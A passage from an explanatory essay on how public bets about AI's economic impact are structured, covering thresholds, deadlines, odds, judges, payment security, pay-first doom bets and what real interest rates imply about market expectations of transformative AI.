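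### The proposition

The two sides should give the event clearly different probabilities, and the event should be close to what they disagree about. These bettors disagree about AI, but their winning condition doesn't mention it. The US economy last grew this fast when the country was arming for the Second World War, so in principle MacAskill could win because of another huge war effort. He could also lose even if superhuman AI existed, if regulation or slow adoption kept it out of most workplaces.

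Leaving the cause of growth out of the bet's terms was probably wise. If MacAskill had to prove that AI was responsible for a boom, economists could argue about it for years. It is hard to think of anything else that would produce 15% growth by 2033 in peacetime. A win for MacAskill would therefore be strong evidence that AI had transformed the economy, but a win for Moll would be much weaker evidence about what AI could do.

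Official statistics can also miss real changes. If AI gave everyone free medical advice, people would be better off, but measured output might hardly move. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Bryan Caplan describes a bet that avoids this problem. Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work, wins $5,000 if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. (Betting on a collapse raises the separate problem of what winnings are worth after a catastrophe.) The two agreed to measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Karnofsky wins if Caplan himself judges it "plausible" that a year qualifies. No published figure can therefore settle the bet. These terms can work between people who trust each other, but they would be a poor model for strangers.

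Settling a bet by an official figure is also risky, because someone can foresee events correctly and still lose on a technicality. *Mantic Monday*, a column on Scott Alexander's site, records the slang word "rulescuck" for such a person. Bettors have to choose between this risk and the risk of a biased or careless judge.

### The measure and the threshold

The growth bettors chose the official figure for real (inflation-adjusted) gross domestic product per capita and named the numbered table in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes it every quarter. Naming the series stops the loser from switching to a more favorable one.

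Moll posted a clause on how to measure the growth. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a deep recession and returns to 100 a year later. It has grown by 17.6% in a year, so MacAskill would win under a simple year-on-year rule, even though output per person is only back where it started. The agreed rule requires each quarter's figure to be at least 15% above the highest figure recorded up to a year before that quarter. In the example, growth over the previous peak is zero, so MacAskill would not win.

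MacAskill posted a clause of his own, that only human beings count in the population. If statisticians one day counted AI systems as people, and there were as many AI systems as Americans, measured output per person would halve, which could hide a real boom. This may never happen, but the clause adds only one sentence to the bet. Each man had looked for a way he could lose unfairly, which is a good exercise for anyone drafting a bet.

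The 15% threshold is far above ordinary forecasts. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon, an economist, expects total output to grow by 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. A decade of ordinary strong growth therefore wouldn't win the bet for MacAskill. But a bet with a single high threshold doesn't distinguish between outcomes below it. If output per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, it would reach two and a half times its starting level, and Moll would still win. Several smaller bets, at 5%, 10% and 15% for example, would show how far each side's view was from the truth.

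### Seventeen conditions at once

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. Instead of relying on one number, he listed 17 conditions and said he would lose if even one failed. Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes him as saying that he chose economic data because vague terms such as AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly".

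Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, opened a market on each condition. The prices below come from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* as it stood in spring 2026.

| Condition for deBoer to win | Price |
|---|---|
| Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) below 0.60 | 92% |
| Median wage in computing and mathematical jobs no more than 60% lower | 92% |
| Five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
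| Inflation averages between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Unemployment at most 18% | 89% |
| Median household income not down more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
| Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | 87% |
| S&P 500 between 60% lower and 225% higher | 87% |
| Professional and business services jobs not down more than 35% | 87% |
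| Top 0.1% hold less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Graduates' wage premium at least 30% | 87% |
| GDP between 30% lower and 35% higher | 86% |
| Jobs in software, accounting, law, consulting and writing not down more than 45% | 85% |
| Top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

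Most of these limits are very generous, but a long list of conditions is much less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of 17 independent conditions had a 98% chance of holding, all of them would hold only 71% of the time (0.98¹⁷). Multiplying Manifold's 17 prices together gives deBoer an 8% chance of winning.

That 8% is far too low, because the conditions aren't independent. A depression or a sudden AI boom would break several at once, and in most other futures nearly all of them would hold. If they always failed together, deBoer's chance would be that of the least likely condition, 71%. In a February snapshot, Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put the chance that all 17 would hold at 61%. That is closer to 71% than to 8%, though play-money prices are rough and the two snapshots come from different dates.

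The weakest condition is also the least clear. DeBoer wrote that no single "occupational category" of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) would lose half its jobs. Traders on Manifold disagreed about whether he meant the broad groups, such as healthcare support, or the narrow occupations within them, such as interpreters and translators. The BLS has about two dozen broad groups and more than 800 narrow occupations. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs within three years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is then about 2% for the broad groups and about 55% for the narrow occupations. Kling warned that deBoer could lose because some tiny category went from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. The forum user zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one (*zeshen's Shortform*). Limiting the condition to categories with at least a million jobs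 would have solved most of the problem.

Other conditions don't name a source. The top 1%'s share of income, for example, has several official and academic estimates, which differ partly in how they treat taxes and benefits. Annual figures on inequality also come out months after the year they describe, so the value for 14 February 2029 won't be available on that day. Another condition says that a wage must be "not more than 60% lower". One Manifold trader asked whether this meant that wages had to fall by 40% for deBoer to win, and another had to read the condition three times.

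Either side could therefore win the bet when it should have lost. DeBoer would lose if AI replaced most translators and changed little else. He would win even if unemployment reached 17% and GDP fell by a quarter, which would be a depression. In a comment under Kling's post, someone who is evidently deBoer defended the wide limits. He said he had found it hard to set thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't break, since unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for other reasons.

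Allowing a few failures would have helped deBoer more than widening the limits. If each of 17 independent conditions has a 98% chance of holding, he has a 71% chance of winning when all of them must hold, but over 99% if he loses only when three or more fail. He could then have set much tighter limits, making the bet a better test of whether the economy was normal.

### The deadline

A bet's deadline should be set for when the two sides' expectations differ most. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning his bet, leaving aside the occupation clause, but expected many or all of deBoer's benchmarks to fall within six or eight years. Kling could therefore have bet on deBoer's side while rejecting his scepticism about AI.

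Alexander, too, objected to the date. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply that his median for AGI was "more like early 2030s", that effects this large might take a few more years, and "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." The article describes this as accepting the wager with an extended timeframe, but deBoer had asked about 2029, so it was a counter-offer.

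TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that deBoer called it motte-and-bailey rhetoric, making a bold claim and defending a modest one when challenged. The charge would be fair if Alexander had predicted an upheaval by 2029. He helped write *AI 2027*, but *My AI Opinions* quotes an earlier statement of his that there was "only like 20% chance" of things going as fast as in that scenario. In June 2026, he thought the most likely future was one in which AGI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and GDP takes off around the end of that decade. On that timeline, even 2036 is a little early for the largest effects.

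The charge applies more to other people. On 13 February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that most white-collar tasks would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". Someone could have offered him a bet with a deadline of August 2027.

A new deadline also requires new thresholds. DeBoer's limit of 35% on GDP growth allows about 10.5% a year over three years, but only 3% a year over ten. His limit of 20% on total productivity growth allows 6.3% a year over three years and 1.8% a year over ten. TBPN Digest puts productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7%. If the two men had changed 2029 to 2036 and kept the same percentages, deBoer could have lost because the economy had a fairly good decade.

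The last quarter that can qualify in the growth bet is the fourth quarter of 2033, and the BEA will first publish that quarter's figure in early 2034. The bettors wrote down both dates, so nobody can claim victory at the end of 2033, before the figure is out.

### Odds and stakes

In the growth bet, MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000 from Moll. At these 4-to-1 odds, he breaks even if the probability of fast growth is 20%. The terms don't include his own estimate of that probability. If he put it at 35%, he could expect to gain 0.35 × $40,000 − 0.65 × $10,000 = $7,500. This equals the total stake multiplied by the gap between his estimate and the break-even probability, or $50,000 × 0.15. If Moll put the probability at 5%, the gap would also be 15 points, and he would expect to gain $7,500 too.

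The deal consists of three separate two-person bets at the same odds. Besides the one between MacAskill and Moll, Albanie and Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. People with different amounts to spare can join such an arrangement without renegotiating the odds, and nobody has to cover anyone else's debts.

DeBoer named a single sum and no odds, which implies even money. At even money, Alexander would have needed at least a 50% chance that some condition would fail, and Manifold's price implied 39%. If he had trusted that price, he would have expected to lose $1,100 by accepting. The two could have kept the 2029 deadline and changed the odds instead. If deBoer had put up $5,000 against $2,500, Alexander's break-even would have been 33%, and at 39% he could have expected to gain $425. Someone as sure of a normal economy as deBoer should have found those terms attractive too.

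Bettors who can't agree on odds could ask an outside forecaster. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. He adds that researchers still need to learn how well they do on less traditional ones. A bet on the arrival of unprecedented AI is far from traditional, and Claude gave only a 0.05% chance to the effort that proved the Riemann hypothesis.

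A bet at long odds reveals a lot about the confidence of the side risking more money, but very little about the other side's. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet, dated 30 December 2024, between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice unless AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage breaks even at a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000), so the terms make sense for him only if he was very confident. Marcus needs just a 9% chance, and according to an update to the announcement, readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds.

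In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, which implied an expected loss of about $16,300 for his side of the bet. The forecast predates the advances of 2025 and 2026, but it shows how generous his terms looked to others at the time.

### The judge

If a published number settles a bet, the judge has little to do. The growth bettors need a neutral arbiter only if the result is disputed or ambiguous, for example because the BEA abandons the series, but they left the choice of arbiter for later. This is the weakest clause in the agreement, since they will have to agree on a person when they are already at odds, and both will know which side each candidate is likely to favor. They could have named someone in August, with a substitute in case that person had died or was unwilling to serve by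 2033.

Marcus and Brundage depend on their judges for almost everything. The ten tasks are:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it;
2. do the same with a new novel;
3. write short biographies and obituaries up to the standard of the New York Times, without inventions;
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases;
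6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help;
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition;
10. turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

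Brundage loses the bet if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. If it fails at the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at all of the other eight, including Nobel-level science. If those eight were independent and AI had a 95% chance of succeeding at each, it would have only a 66% chance of succeeding at all of them. Brundage needs a 91% chance to break even, which would require almost 99% on each task.

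The Lean-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in late 2026 has helped him by making the tenth task look much more achievable. It may not be enough, because the two bettors changed the test after the mathematician Daniel Litt, who has his own bet on AI and mathematics with Tamay Besiroglu, raised concerns about the original wording. The test now covers only proofs that rely on material already in formal libraries, or within a few pages of it, and requires success on 20 papers out of 20. A system that managed 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time. The bettors have not fixed how many extra pages are allowed, which the announcement gives as "N [TBA]".

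The same proof could count towards the ninth task. Sensible judges could disagree about whether a great theorem is a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, given that mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and about whether Levent Alpöge's choice of approach was more than "little" human involvement.

There is less evidence on the other tasks. By August 2026 AI could play a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, but the fourth task covers almost any new game. If Erdil is right that AI will beat any game on Steam in 2027, it will do so just in time for the bet's deadline. Anthropic's figures on how much of its code Claude writes don't show whether AI can write 10,000 lines without bugs. There is no accepted test for the books and screenplays.

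The tasks left the two men little choice but to give their judges broad discretion. Judges may consult anyone and take months. They also have to decide what would have been feasible with modest effort, which the announcement puts at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Without this clause, Brundage could lose merely because no company bothered to build a system for summarising films. Metaculus's "weakly general" AI question has the same problem with its old video game. But the clause also requires the judges to rule on systems that nobody has built. The announcement doesn't name the judges, and says only that both men must agree on the panel.

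The wiki page *Peter Miller* describes a standing offer from Saar Wilf, an entrepreneur, and his team at Rootclaim to bet $100,000 on any of their published analyses. If the answer will eventually become known, the two sides wait for it. Otherwise, they debate on video before a panel. Both sides agree on the panel before the debate, as the growth bettors could have done.

### Early settlement

MacAskill's side wins as soon as any quarter's figures meet the condition, so Moll's side can't win until the last quarter is over. If the figures for the second quarter of 2030 meet the condition, the bet ends in 2030 and the losers pay at once. Without a clause ending the bet early, a loser could delay paying until 2034 in the hope of a crash, even though a later crash wouldn't change the fact that the condition had been met.

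When a bet can settle early, it matters which version of a figure counts. The BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's output over about three months, and revises them later. If the first estimate showed growth of 15.1% and the third showed 14.8%, the winner would depend on which estimate the bettors used. They agreed that if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will rely on the third estimate for that quarter. Any release outside that range can settle the bet, and revisions after settlement don't count.

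Read literally, the rule slightly favours MacAskill, because he wins if any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter. He wins if the BEA first reports 14% and revises the same quarter to 16% two years later, and he still wins if it first reports 16% and later revises that to 14%. Revisions of that size are rare, so the advantage is small, but the bettors could have removed it by using the third estimate in every case.

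Bets that rely on judgement need a rule for early claims even more. In June 2022 Alexander bet that AI would learn to draw complicated scenes correctly within three years. According to a summary of *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025), he claimed victory that September, but an independent evaluation found the pictures insufficient. He still had almost three years left, so the failed claim caused him only some embarrassment. The terms of a bet should specify who checks an early claim and whether the bettor can claim again if it fails.

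### Inflation and the form of payment

The growth bettors fixed their stakes in August 2026 dollars and will adjust them by the US consumer price index. If prices rise by 3% a year, Moll's $40,000 will be about $50,000 by early 2034. Without the adjustment, inflation wouldn't change the odds, because it shrinks both stakes equally, but it would make a later payment worth less. The adjustment protects Moll and Ho more, because they can't collect before 2034, whereas MacAskill's side might win years earlier.

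The bet uses a different price index here from the one that determines the winner. The BEA adjusts output using the prices of everything the economy produces, while the consumer index tracks the prices of what households buy. Since the terms name both indexes, nobody can later argue that one should have been used for both purposes.

Four of the five will receive cash if they win. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or reducing the risk of human extinction. The terms say "a charity he chooses", which could mean either man. The listed examples, which include METR and Redwood Research, narrow the choice enough that a dispute seems unlikely, but using a name instead of "he" would have prevented one.

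A bet whose stakes go to charity is weaker evidence of what the bettors believe than one that pays the winner cash. Marcus and Brundage both pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins, so neither saves money by being right. If Brundage wins, he will still give away $20,000, but to a charity he has picked himself. The 91% break-even still applies to the money each man gets to direct, but if Brundage thought Marcus's charity was nearly as good as his own, losing would do little harm except to his reputation.

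### Security for payment

The growth bettors didn't deposit their stakes with anyone. Their summary describes the deal as an honour commitment backed by reputation, so there is counterparty risk, the chance that the loser doesn't pay. If MacAskill thought there was a 90% chance that Moll would pay, his break-even probability would rise from 20% to about 22%. At a 50% chance, it would be 33%. Public terms and well-known names reduce this risk, although Ho would owe $200,000 on the same day if he lost.

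Escrow, where a third party holds the stakes until the bet ends, would remove most of this risk but would be expensive. Moll and Ho would have to lock up $240,000 for more than seven years to win at most $60,000. If they could otherwise earn 4% a year on that money, and the escrow account paid no interest, they would give up about $80,000, so they would lose money even if they were certain to win. Escrow makes more sense when the bet is short, the stakes are nearly equal, or the money can stay invested.

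Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, collects the stakes at the start and invests them while the bet runs. The stakes are donations, so neither bettor can get the money back. In the site's first bet, from 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side. A machine passes a Turing test if people who chat with it in writing can't tell it from a human. Each man put up $10,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

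Kapor and Kurzweil also defined the test in detail, because people had disagreed for decades about what passing it meant. Three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as good as that of two of the volunteers.

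Because the stakes were paid in advance, the money will be there even if one of the men goes broke or dies during the bet's 27 years. But each man gave up his $10,000 in 2002, whatever happens by 2029. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 80% since 2002, so without investment returns the $20,000 would now buy only about what $11,000 bought then.

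## Betting on outcomes that would make the winnings worthless

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't profit from an ordinary bet on that outcome. They would have to pay if they were wrong, and they wouldn't be alive to collect if they were right, even if the stakes were held in escrow. A person can therefore be certain that AI will kill everyone and still refuse every such bet.

People who expect AI to make the world enormously rich have a milder version of the same problem, because an extra $10,000 matters less to someone who can already afford almost anything. People who expect upheaval may doubt that courts will still enforce debts or that money will still buy what they need.

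### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Suppose a dollar won after AI has transformed the economy is worth *v* times as much as a dollar in an ordinary world. The believer's break-even probability is then their stake divided by the sum of their stake and *v* times the other side's stake. In an even-money bet, that probability is 50% if *v* is 1, 67% if *v* is 0.5 and 91% if *v* is 0.1. If *v* is zero, even a believer who is certain to win gains nothing.

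In the bet on explosive growth, William MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000 from Benjamin Moll, so he breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%. If he thought money would be worth half as much to him after the boom, his break-even probability would be 33%. Moll's would also rise to 33% if he agreed about the value of money, because losing $40,000 would matter less to him. Both men could still have sound reasons to accept the bet, but MacAskill would have to put the probability above 33% and Moll below it, rather than either side of the 20% that the odds suggest.

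It isn't clear that *v* is below 1. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Decker, 2025) points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of the old ones. If a future dollar could buy a treatment that adds years of healthy life, it might be worth more than a dollar today. Wealth might also decide who benefits from AI. In the economic model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households accept lower returns because owning wealth before transformative AI arrives gives them an advantage. Two people with identical timelines could therefore want different odds.

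### Paying the believer first

The usual solution for bets on extinction is for the doubter to pay now and the believer to repay a larger sum if the world is still here on an agreed date. Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for US inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017).

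The terms make it hard for Yudkowsky to win. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Caplan would win even after a disaster that killed billions. He would also win if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to destroy the world, but he would be dead and unable to collect. For that reason, Caplan said he would gladly have let the bet cover every cause of extinction at the same odds.

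Let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world before 2030. Yudkowsky receives $100 and expects to repay $200 × (1 − *p*), so with no interest he breaks even when *p* is 50%. At a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 2% a year, $100 in 2017 grows to $129 by 2030. He then breaks even when 200 × (1 − *p*) equals 129, which makes *p* about 35%.

| Real interest rate | Value of the $100 by 2030 | Break-even chance of doom |
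|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 1% | $114 | 43% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | about 0% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, Caplan could have doubled his money without betting, so he described the deal as primarily a bet that real rates would stay below that level.

The bet does not show that Yudkowsky gave doom by 2030 a chance of 35% or more. In a comment under the announcement, he explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan had kept winning his bets, and Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use that streak to keep the world alive. He also warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance".

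### Why the bet is a loan

The economist Scott Sumner asked under the same post whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Extinction cancels every debt, so Yudkowsky had in effect borrowed $100 at 5.5% above inflation. If a bank had lent him the money at 2%, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing if everyone was dead. That loan would be better for him whatever the chance of extinction. The 35% figure applies only to someone who discounts future money at 2% a year but can't borrow at that rate.

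Caplan's opinion about AI also matters surprisingly little. If he would otherwise have saved the $100 at 2%, extinction would have made those savings worthless too. He only has to compare what he would have if the world survives, which is $200 with the bet if Yudkowsky pays, and $129 without it. He comes out ahead on average if Yudkowsky is at least 65% likely to pay.

That trust has to last 13 years. One commenter thought the bet depended mainly on whether both men, or their heirs, would remember to settle it. Sincere believers are also a worse credit risk, because someone who is sure the world will end has little reason to keep money for the repayment. Escrow can't solve this, because a believer who locks up $200 to receive $100 has $100 less to spend before the end than if they had never bet.

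The early payment also helps the believer only if they spend it before the predicted disaster. If they invest it until the deadline, they either die without using it or survive and owe more than they received. A pay-first bet suits someone who can't borrow cheaply and has an urgent use for the money, such as a last holiday or a campaign to prevent the disaster.

Yudkowsky had made a different kind of bet in 2008. A reader of Caplan's post reported paying him $10 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would profit on average if the chance of both happening is below 1%. This bet bears more directly on whether such an AI would be fatal, but it can't show that Yudkowsky was right, because he keeps the $10 both if everyone dies and if nobody ever builds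 the AI.

### Vasco Grilo's offers

A larger pay-first bet followed in 2024. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He looked for someone very worried about AI and found Greg Colbourn, who expected AGI within five years and put the chance of doom if AGI came at about 90%. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

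In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes sending €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they will pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation. Grilo reasoned that shares might earn him 5% a year after inflation, or 20% over the life of the bet, which would turn €10,000 into €12,000. To match that, he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment (12,000 / 20,000), and he expected about 90% of the benefit.

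Doubling the debt in three years and eight months is a real interest rate of about 21% a year for Colbourn. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, objected that Colbourn could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI himself and repay about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could get loans secured on cryptocurrency at about 10%, though the rate might rise above 15%. He would owe about €14,200 by January 2028 at 10%, or about €16,700 at 15%. Either is cheaper than the bet, although he could lose the collateral if the price of his cryptocurrency fell.

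Colbourn's main reason was publicity. He hoped a large public bet would persuade others to take the danger seriously. He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that amount in 2028. Another commenter replied that people who accept poor financial terms to promote a cause make bets less useful as evidence of belief. That criticism is fair, because nobody can work out Colbourn's probability from the terms, though his willingness to pay so much does suggest that he is sincere.

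Finding doubters was also difficult. Colbourn said he had spent nearly a year offering similar bets of up to $250,000 on X and had found one taker, for about $30. He considered using his house as security but had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. In 2026 Caplan accepted a small version, paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). That is a return of over 19% a year, compared with 5.5% in the original bet. Caplan writes that nobody else had tried to make the bet with him since 2017, but Colbourn said in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan without success, so his offer may never have reached Caplan.

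Grilo also offered a more ordinary bet in January 2025. He would pay $10,000 if a Metaculus question established by the end of 2028 that superintelligent AI had arrived, and would receive $10,000 if it didn't, with both sums adjusted for inflation. People who expected superintelligence soon raised several objections:

- By the time Metaculus recognised superintelligence, the decisions that mattered most for safety would already have been made, so a donor could do less good with the winnings. One critic compared it to betting on a nuclear war.
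- The Metaculus question depended on the site's disputed definition of "weak" AGI, so it might never settle cleanly.
- Many people with short timelines also expect superintelligence to be disastrous, and doubted that they would be paid or be alive to collect. One would have preferred payment first, and would have begun to consider repaying $15,000 for $10,000, but not $20,000.

Grilo answered that donations could still do good after superintelligence arrived, and offered to move the deadline. In his example, a believer gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by the new date and thinks Grilo would then pay with 80% probability. The believer expects to gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08 of the stake, or $800. This calculation accounts for the risk of not being paid, but not for money being worth less after superintelligence. If a dollar is then worth half as much to the believer, the same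 bet has an expected loss of $1,600. Grilo said he had proposed similar bets to prominent people who worry about AI, but none had accepted.

Grilo did agree to a bet with David Manheim, a superforecaster, in May 2025 on a less dramatic event. Grilo wins $1,000 if US unemployment in 2027 is below 8% and loses $2,000 if it isn't, so he needs a 67% chance of winning to break even, and Manheim needs 33%. Money should still be useful at 8% unemployment, which removes the main difficulty. But the result will be weaker evidence about AI, because an ordinary recession could win the bet for Manheim.

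### If everyone expected it, interest rates should rise

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that doomers who took their own view seriously would do so. This goes too far, because someone who gives doom by 2030 a 30% chance still has a 70% chance of having to repay the debt. Someone trying to prevent doom will also need money and a good reputation for as long as the world lasts. But the weaker claim that such people should save somewhat less is reasonable. If enough investors shared their view, their behavior should affect the whole economy.

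In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using real interest rates to test whether markets expect AI to raise the growth of world output above 30% a year or to cause human extinction. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save, because they expect to be much richer or to be dead. If people save less, less money is available to lend, so real interest rates should rise. Share prices are a worse guide, because hopes of rapid growth may push them up while fear of extinction pushes them down.

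The standard formula for the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *g* is the expected growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Chow and colleagues illustrate the effect of extinction risk with someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be gone next year. That person would want to borrow $10 at any real rate below 100%, because they see only a 50% chance of having to repay it.

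They also put published AI timelines into a model. A 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043 implied a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, against 2.8% with no chance of it. A 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely to come soon, or they were making an enormous mistake that believers could exploit.

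Believers could exploit it by borrowing, or by betting that bond prices would fall, as they do when interest rates rise. Paul Christiano has said publicly that he made such a bet against 30-year government bonds. But this trade has the original difficulty, since it pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the profit. If AI went from harmless to fatal overnight, they would never change their minds in time. Borrowing to spend now doesn't depend on what other investors come to believe.

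This also weakens the case for trusting the market. Prices are usually informative because people who spot a mistake can profit by correcting it, but here the profit may come too late or never. The test also measures expectations about growth and extinction rather than about AI's abilities. AI could match people at most intellectual work years before the economy grew by 30% a year, if it ever grew that fast. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence against imminent explosive growth than against AGI.

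A deeper objection is that transformative AI might not raise rates at all. Decker's point about better goods implies that people might save more for a future in which money buys more valuable things. Inequality could also increase saving, because if the gains go to people who own shares, everyone else may expect to become poorer and want safe savings. Chow and colleagues had replied that the wealthy few would dominate the market, so their wish to save less should count most. But Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a newer paper by Caleb Maresca, in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier model, in which people race to accumulate wealth, had predicted strong upward pressure on rates. The opposite results from his two models show that such predictions depend heavily on their assumptions.

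### What bond markets have done since

Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first made the argument. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the US 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought this was still far too low to suggest that markets expected 30% growth soon, but conceded that a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect. Robertson reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) that by August, real borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade.

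Interest rates can rise for reasons unrelated to investors' views on AI, so the rise from 1.6% to 2.75% does not show that investors now think transformative AI is more likely, even though it is about what the 2023 model would predict if they had gone from ruling it out to giving it a 20% chance by 2043. Robertson links the increase to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. A company that borrows to build data centres raises the demand for loans whether or not its lenders expect explosive economic growth.

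One way to separate these causes is to look at how markets react to AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds (the returns investors get by holding them) fell around the releases, whereas the simple theory predicts a rise. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for AGI.

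Under that theory, the average release made investors expect annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or made them see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as slightly less likely. Both are odd responses to good news about AI progress, and falling yields may have other explanations. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations, and Andrews and Farboodi note that AI might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. The type of model may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of models that anyone could download.

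Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, asked whether AI news could explain the rise in the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. That rate has risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, but in the three-day windows around AI releases, their four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rise remained unexplained. Investors may also learn about AI gradually between releases, which this method would miss.

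Falls in AI share prices in autumn 2026 were another test, but the result was no clearer. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that bond yields fell sharply in October as AI shares sold off. Investors could have been expecting less from AI, or they could have been frightened and buying government bonds for safety. When AI shares sold off further in early November, long-term yields barely moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that government deficits, not AI, were keeping yields high.

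## Why people decline bets, and how much a refusal shows

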